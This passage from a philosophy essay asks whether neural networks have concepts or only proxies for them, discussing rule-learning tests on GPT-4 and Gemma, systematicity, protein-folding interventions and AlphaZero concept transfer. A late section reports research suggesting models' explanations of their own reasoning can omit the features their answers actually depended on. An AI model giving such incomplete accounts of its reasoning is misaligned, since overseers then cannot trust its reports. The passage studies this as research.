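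Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model that combines logical operations from a library into candidate rules and calculates how probable each rule is given the examples. The Bayesian model found an equivalent rule for 82.4 percent of the simpler rules and 22.7 percent of the harder ones. GPT-4 tended to list combinations of features instead. For "circle or blue", it gave a clumsy but equivalent rule, "blue or a yellow or green circle". For "same color as another object", it listed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green, a rule that fitted only 39 percent of the objects it had already seen.

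Loo and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may not have expected a sorting task to depend on other objects, so the results don't establish that it lacked a usable concept of *some* or *all*. People may also rely on lists of features for such rules, but attempts to get them to state their rules precisely have failed.

The remaining experiments tested whether a language model learns as people do, object by object. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B a little further to predict how many people would call each object wudsy. On new lists of objects, its predictions explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model's did. A copy trained instead on the correct labels was right 92.7 percent of the time but explained only 57.6 percent of the variation, so learning the rules does not by itself explain the better fit.

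The copy trained on people's answers might have memorised how people respond to each rule, since the new lists used the same 112 rules. To check this, Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the further training, and the model predicted people's answers to them about as well as before. Many of the 20 recombined parts of the other rules. For example, the model might have seen "circle xor blue" but not "circle xor (not blue)". The further training made almost no difference on two rules outside the 112, about which colour was in the majority or minority for a shape. These required a kind of comparison that none of the 112 used. When the researchers also trained the model on the minority rule, its R² for people's answers to the majority rule rose only from 0 to 0.22.

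The experiments support recombination more than the kind of generalisation that Clark required. The models could build "wudsy" from familiar logical parts, but there is little sign that they adapted to an unfamiliar kind of rule. It is also unknown whether Gemma, the model whose answers best matched people's as it learned, used the sort of rules that GPT-4 reported. Loo and colleagues argue that their results make language models serious candidates for a theory of human logical thought, but they leave open what the model's "or" is. If it performs only part of the logical operator's function, or all of it for only a limited range of inputs, it would be what Boge calls a proxy for *or*.

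### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain systematicity, the capacity that Camp regards as the core of having concepts. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that stores the sentence as a relation with three slots can fill the slots in another order. A network might respond correctly to the whole sentence without having separate states for Ann, Bill and Claire, but then it could handle the other order only by accident.

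*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) rejects a prominent claim to have answered this argument. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on many invented mini-languages. In one, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. The network had to work out a combination it had not seen from a few examples, and it did so about as accurately as people. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training and was inconsistent even on many problems of a familiar kind. Its training included rules such as "repeat five times" but no output longer than eight discs. Millière and Buckner report that critics have found it fails on several variations, including longer repetitions.

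These failures are strong evidence that Lake and Baroni's training method does not produce systematicity. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which have far more parameters and learn from ordinary text. Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that no amount of correct behaviour would be enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They imagine a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store them as a list and use all four perfectly, but the list would not explain why everybody who can use one of the sentences can use the others. Researchers would have to find separate states for a, b and R inside the network and show how it combines them.

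Some evidence of this kind comes from a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, which Millière and Buckner describe. It examined how language models keep track of which property belongs to which thing. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, for example, a model has to avoid mixing up the colours. On such tasks, the models added the same abstract pattern to the states for a thing and its property, and a different pattern to the states for the next pair. These patterns do not depend on which things and properties they join, so the same mechanism can handle new pairs. It remains disputed whether this amounts to the slots that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

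Evidence from behavioural tests on transformers is mixed, partly because researchers disagree about what the tests measure. Standard transformers do almost perfectly at putting known words into familiar sentence structures, but they fail almost completely when the structure is new, for example when test sentences nest phrases more deeply than the one or two levels seen in training. However, in 2024 Wu and colleagues traced some of these failures to accidental features of the test's notation. When they changed the notation without changing the meaning, the networks did much better.

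*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined larger models with questions that combine two steps. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but fail when someone asks for the birth year of the book's author. The study counts such a case as part of a "compositionality gap":

gap = share of cases in which x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) are right but x → g(f(x)) is wrong

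Here x is the book, f(x) its author and g(f(x)) the author's year of birth. Earlier researchers found this gap in GPT-3, and the new study found it in more recent models too. The gap shows that combining the steps is a separate difficulty, but not that models cannot combine them. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude models could answer similar questions by first identifying a spider that the question described but did not name.

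Models can also learn links that work in only one direction. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. This is more troubling for semantic plasticity than a failure in a long puzzle. A student who has learned that a certain protein causes a disease can normally also say what causes the disease. A model that cannot do this has learned to answer one question without fully connecting the two concepts.

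*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for logic. Language models could follow a single chain of statements such as "all A are B, all B are C", but had more trouble when a problem combined several chains with other kinds of statement. Extending a familiar pattern seems easier for these models than combining different patterns.

How much such failures matter depends on what the models are compared with. Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind a system in which recombination is guaranteed, but people sometimes fail to combine things they know. On Boge's modest account, we attribute concepts to explain what people and animals actually do, so human performance is the fairer comparison. By that standard, the failure to reverse simple facts is the most serious of these results, because people who understand both terms rarely fail this way.

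### From features to concepts

Beckmann and Queloz accept that models rely on shallow shortcuts for some tasks, but argue that the same models also have better mechanisms. They distinguish three levels of understanding. The lowest, conceptual understanding, requires features that unite different descriptions of the same thing. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has to respond to many descriptions of that bridge, and more strongly to it than to other bridges or landmarks. It also has to affect the model's output, and the steering experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that it does.

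A language model learns its features during training and combines them when it processes text. The word "bank" starts with a general pattern of activity. If "mud" and "fish" occur nearby, attention heads bring information from those words to "bank", and the pattern shifts towards the meaning "side of a river". Later parts of the layer can then add related features, as when the feature for *cat* activates those for *mammal* and *furriness*. This looks like the semantic net that Newen and Bartels require. However, the experiments that Beckmann and Queloz cite for this last step concern facts about particular subjects, so they are less direct evidence for a net of general categories.

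Philosophers often add that a thinker must be able to apply a concept incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz discuss two ways a model could meet this condition. Some philosophers think it is enough that people can judge an application right or wrong, as they do when they rank a model's answers. Others require the model's internal state to have the function of representing a particular thing. Training could give a unit the function of representing trees, for example, which would make its response to a lamp post a mistake.

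Millière and Buckner explain how an experiment could distinguish a mistaken representation from a mistake that arises later. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers first check whether its activations encode the subject as singular or plural. If they encode it as plural, the researchers shift only that encoding towards singular. If the model now writes "is", its original mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject. If the activations already encoded the subject as singular, the model represented it correctly but failed to use that information. The same procedure could help to show whether a model lacks a concept or has it but fails to use it.

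Beckmann and Queloz describe features as functionally analogous to concepts. Their evidence clearly supports calling features proxies for concepts, because a feature can unite many descriptions and lead to appropriate answers even if it fails elsewhere. It supports calling features concepts only if anything that performs enough of a concept's functions counts as one, and the failures of recombination are a reason to doubt that every feature performs enough of them.

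Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks the more basic question of whether these models ever use representations or only memorise text and look up likely continuations. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use this information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto that someone could use only to soak up spilled milk would meet the first condition but not the second.

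Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when Y is known. If the four pairs in the small network that compares two colours are equally common, the uncertainty about whether the objects differ starts at 1 bit, as for a fair coin. Knowing the activation of h₁ reduces it to 0.69 bits on average, so h₁ carries 0.31 bits. If someone cut the connection from h₁ to the output, h₁ would fail the last condition.

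On Yetman's account, a system can represent something and still fail at a task, just as someone who always holds a map upside down gets lost in a predictable way but still has a map. A proxy must do what the concept does in every task in T. A model's wrong answers can therefore show that a state is not a proxy for a given concept in those tasks without showing that the model represents nothing. Yetman concludes that representations do drive some of what language models do, but he explicitly takes no position on whether they are concepts. His account alone does not establish that they are concepts or that they are proxies, though it makes both descriptions more plausible if it is right.

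### Lavender by the front door

In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Nicholas Shea argues that human concepts connect general reasoning to more specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement. In *Distinctively Human*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher applies his theory to language models. People deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can reason that lavender is a plant and plants need light. They can also picture the bush, imagine the sound of bees and remember how it grew in another garden. Fisher argues that language models cannot picture, imagine or remember lavender in this way because they have never seen, smelled or picked it. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory in which to store facts about it, and generate each answer afresh.

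The claim about memory is only partly right. Beckmann and Queloz review intervention studies which found that particular layers add stored information about a subject when a text mentions it, so a model does have a lasting store of facts about lavender, but ordinary conversations do not add to it. Fisher's argument about the senses is stronger, though someone who has never smelled lavender can still have the concept.

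Fisher concludes that language models lack genuine concepts, at least for now, but leaves open whether they can reason abstractly as people do. If they can, the term "proxy" fits her argument well. A model's internal state for *lavender* would then serve in place of the concept when the model answers questions about soil and light, but not for imagining how the bush would look by the door.

In his reply to her, Shea is less willing to make simulation a condition for having concepts. He suggests that if a language model learns from text which colours resemble each other, it might already have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. Developers can also give models pictures, video or control of a robot. He thinks it may be harder to build a "global playground", where the results of different specialised systems fit together into one imagined situation. In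 the lavender example, the bush, the bees and the front door have to belong to the same scene.

Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define more or less broadly. A demanding definition could require working memory, control of attention, rich stores of information and the global playground, in which case current language models have at most proxies for concepts. A less demanding definition could require only general-purpose combination, so that young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. Language models would have them too, to the extent that they can recombine their states freely, but the mixed results on recombination don't settle whether they can. Shea allows that even the elements of human deliberation may turn out not to be freely recombinable. If so, he writes, we would revise our theory of concepts rather than decide that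 people have none.

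## Networks that use features for which people have no concept

A network might succeed by using a feature for which people have no concept. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem. Unlike the horse Clever Hans, who got his sums right by watching his trainer, an actually smart Hans would get them right by noticing something real that his trainer had missed.

The problem arises only if a network develops a proxy for a feature that people find hard or impossible to recognise. The feature must also be present throughout a large, complicated data set and be very useful for prediction. Suppose a network predicts from blood samples which patients will respond to a drug, and remains accurate in new hospitals. If it relies on a pattern that spans hundreds of measurements and that no doctor has a concept for, doctors can use the predictions, but they can't say what the responsive patients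 have in common or use the pattern to design a better drug.

Boge says that networks won't inevitably use features for which people have no concept, and his evidence that they are likely to is indirect. Networks that classified particle collisions extracted information that physicists have to calculate from several measurements, and Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers rely on useful features that people cannot see. But physicists already had names for the quantities in the collisions, and people can recognise a panda in an image without the features they cannot see. In neither case did a network go beyond human science by using an unknown feature. Boge expects such cases because physics has needed strange concepts before. Physicists developed the concepts of spin and entanglement only after working back and forth between evidence and theory for a long time, and he thinks a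 network could develop a state comparable to such a concept without any theory.

### A proxy for a concept that nobody has

The definition of a proxy allows for networks that use features for which people have no concept. Boge describes a set of tasks, T, that a concept and a network state both serve, and a larger set, T*. The larger set also includes tasks at which the network succeeds using its proxies but no person succeeds using the concepts now available.

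However, a proxy must play the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T. If nobody has a concept for the feature, there is nothing to compare the network's state with. A state for *mass*, by contrast, might play the same roles in T as a physicist's concept and also help with tasks the physicist can't do. This fits the definition, but then people already have the right concept and only lack a way of applying it to those tasks.

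We could instead include concepts that people might form in the future. This seems closer to what Boge has in mind, since he imagines a proxy that "would have to be paralleled by a novel, exotic concept". But nobody can observe the causal roles of a concept that no one has yet. If the feature is too complicated for a human mind, people may never form such a concept, and then the state would not be a proxy for anything. Scientists would have the same difficulty whenever a network uses reliable information that people cannot identify, whatever we call the state that carries it.

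### What AlphaFold2 has and has not taught biologists

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids and from the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences help because if two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often goes with a mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. Researchers were already using this pattern, which is one reason Jones and Thornton found little that was new in the method.

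Boge opens his paper by quoting a staff member at Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, who said that AlphaFold has improved prediction but "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure". Boge dates the comment to January 2020, before AlphaFold2 won its contest, so it must be about the earlier AlphaFold. The point applies to both programs, because they predict a protein's shape without explaining why the chain folds that way. Biologists might still find reasons by studying the networks.

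In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this for the protein predictors ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold2). Each has a long stack of processing blocks that work on two sets of internal states, one for single amino acids and one for pairs. The researchers looked at two simple shapes: the helix, where the chain coils, and the hairpin, where it doubles back so that two strands lie side by side.

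Researchers copied a network's internal states for a hairpin in one protein and inserted them while the network processed a helical part of another protein. They also did the reverse. The network has one set of states for single amino acids and another for pairs. When the researchers replaced both sets in every block, about 40 percent of some 10,000 attempts produced the inserted shape. They then repeated the successful attempts, replacing one set in one block at a time. Replacing the states for single amino acids worked mainly in the first eight blocks, while replacing the states for pairs worked only from about block 25.

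To find out what information the early blocks pass on, Lu and colleagues tested for electric charge. Opposite charges on facing strands can hold a hairpin together. The researchers subtracted the average state of negatively charged amino acids from that of positively charged ones, which gave a pattern v for charge. They then changed the states s on the two sides of a helical region in opposite directions:

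s′ = s + αv on one side

s′ = s − αv on the other side

where α sets the strength. Hairpins formed in all three networks, mainly when the researchers intervened in early blocks. As a check, they gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge in ESMFold, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In late blocks, linear probes could read the distances between amino acids from the states for pairs, with an R² of about 0.9. Steering these states towards shorter distances also produced hairpins.

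The states for charge and distance therefore play some of the role that those concepts play when a biochemist explains a hairpin, so they are good candidates for proxies. Lu and colleagues say that a structural biologist would recognise the mechanisms, so at least part of what these networks do doesn't depend on unknown features. But the researchers tested for charge because biologists already knew that it mattered, and this method can't reveal concepts that nobody has yet. Helices and hairpins are also among the simplest shapes, and replacing the states failed more often than it worked.

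Sparse autoencoders can find features in a network's activations without being given a list of concepts, but someone still has to recognise what each feature stands for. Researchers had previously used them on the language model that supplies ESMFold with its starting states. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies them to the later part of ESMFold, which predicts the protein's structure.

Protein predictors might also be beyond human understanding even if they use only familiar features. They could combine charge, distance and other known quantities in so many ways that nobody can follow the calculation. Biologists would then have all the concepts they need but lack an overview of how they fit together, which would be a different problem from the one Boge describes. The experiments on folding do not yet show which problem biologists face.

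### From the Rydberg formula to Bohr's atom

Prediction ran ahead of understanding long before there were neural networks. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, and in the late 1880s Johannes Rydberg published a formula for them:

1/λ = R (1/n² − 1/m²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant of about 10.97 million per metre, and n and m are whole numbers, with m the larger. For n = 2 and m = 3, the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, which is a red line in the spectrum. For m = 4 it is about 486 nanometres, a blue-green line. The formula doesn't explain why whole numbers matter.

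Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained the formula about 25 years later. In this model an electron can have only certain energies, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one energy to a lower one. The whole numbers n and m label these energies. According to Boge, Bohr said that the formula had greatly influenced him, although Rydberg had known none of the concepts in Bohr's model. A formula can therefore lead people to new concepts without containing those concepts or even proxies for them.

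The case gives some reason to hope that people will come to understand what networks find. But Bohr had an unusually good clue in the formula, which has one constant and two whole numbers. Any physicist could ask what the whole numbers counted. A network with millions of parameters offers no such clue unless researchers can extract one. SciNet was an attempt to force a network to produce a similarly short description by giving it only a handful of latent units.

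Scientists also have a method for getting from an unexplained pattern to a new concept. When two things vary together, they often suppose that both have an unseen common cause and then look for it. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) gives two examples. Scientists explained disturbances in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also proved irregular, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it does not exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularities.

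A feature that nobody understands could start a similar search, because its success at prediction is a pattern that needs an explanation. The search for Vulcan failed because astronomers used a concept they already had, *planet*, where they needed a new account of gravity. Researchers can make the same mistake when they label a network's states.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge that people lack, because programs play it far better than people do and anyone can test a new idea on the board. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues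 (2025) searched the same program for concepts that people do not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a task, which is a looser standard than the modest account sets.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that the program rated best and compared it with a worse one. They then looked for a pattern v, involving as few units as possible, that met the condition

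v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better continuation and z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. (The condition needs a minimum gap between the two sides, because otherwise a pattern of zeros would satisfy it.) To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions in which two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

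Most of the patterns were not useful, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions that illustrate a pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the patterns.
2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining pattern from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce in the network, and then from those that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a pattern only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed a further 27.1 percent.

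Out of 1,000 patterns, only about 17 would pass both steps. However, a pattern could pass the novelty filter only because grandmasters rarely reach the positions in which it matters, even if they would know what to do there.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in an experiment. They solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, and nobody told them what the puzzles had in common. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

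| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses have a standard error of at least 0.32 when calculated in the usual way. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still evidence of learning, but it comes from only four people.

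It is also uncertain what the players learned. They may simply have come to expect moves that look wrong to a human. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level search for unobvious ideas anyway. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero moves would have helped settle the question. The researchers had used such a comparison when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. They present the experiment with people as a proof of concept.

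In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White gave up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White was better off after the sacrifice. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles but, after studying puzzles like this one, solved two of four new ones.

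Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. Schut and colleagues found that many of the concepts were new combinations like this one. They count both new ideas and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn unfamiliar combinations than that they can learn a concept unrelated to any they have.

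The work on AlphaZero shows a way round the difficulty with the definition of a proxy. Once a player has learned to use an idea in new positions, researchers can compare AlphaZero's state with the player's concept and test whether the two play the same roles. But a player who finds the right move may still not know why it works, and Boge wants concepts that scientists can build theories with. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because grandmasters can take in a position at a glance and judge a continuation for themselves. Nobody can see how a protein will fold by looking at its list of amino acids.

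### Whether a system with concepts could explain itself

Boge argues that proxies make the problem worse. A system with real concepts could probably communicate, and so teach people what it had discovered. One with only proxies would connect meaningful things with meaningless ones, so its explanations would probably sound like nonsense even when its decisions were based on something valuable. His example is PaLM, a Google language model that could write out the steps of its reasoning. Critics suspected that the published examples were its best ones.

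A system can have concepts without being able to explain them. On the modest account, the parrot Alex has concepts, but he could not have explained them to anyone. Even fluent speakers may struggle to convey a new idea. Boge quotes the physicist Leonard Susskind's joke that nobody has ever understood how Heisenberg came up with matrix mechanics. Part of the difficulty lies with the listener. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to them, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

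A system can also produce useful reasoning whether or not it has concepts. Language models can now write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program can check every step. A proof that passes is valid even if the model has only proxies, which counts against the prediction that such a system's reasoning would be nonsense. But a valid proof may not explain why the theorem is true, and it need not reveal how the model found it. Predictions about proteins or patients don't usually follow from agreed axioms, so there is usually no similar proof to check.

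When a network uses features for which people have no concept, people would have to rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. Evidence on the accuracy of such accounts is mixed. Claude models could usually name a concept Gurnee and colleagues had planted, but they tracked the length of a line largely outside the internal states they use for reports. A good explanation is also weak evidence of how a model works, since the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly.

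These findings suggest a different danger from the one Boge expected. A model might produce a sensible explanation in familiar terms that leaves out the unfamiliar feature on which its answer depended. If the explanation were nonsense, researchers would at least know that something was missing. They could test a sensible explanation by changing the state it refers to and checking whether the answer changes, but this requires access to the model's internals.

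### Inscrutable features as an opportunity

According to Boge, Buckner sees features that people cannot understand more as an opportunity than as a problem. Buckner distinguishes artefacts from real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. A network that finds such a pattern could give scientists something to investigate that they would never have noticed themselves.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. People find *green* natural and *grue* absurd, and Goodman asked what justifies this preference.

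A feature that seems as odd as *grue* might still be a reliable basis for prediction, so strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject it. Success on past data is not enough to show that a feature is reliable, since *green* and *grue* agree on all past cases. Researchers need data on which an artefact and a real pattern would lead to different predictions. For the network that predicts responses to a drug, they could use blood samples from other laboratories with other equipment. If the predictions fail on those samples, the feature was probably an artefact. If they hold, doctors can use them to choose treatments before anyone understands the feature, but a chemist who wants to design a better drug still has to find out what the feature is.
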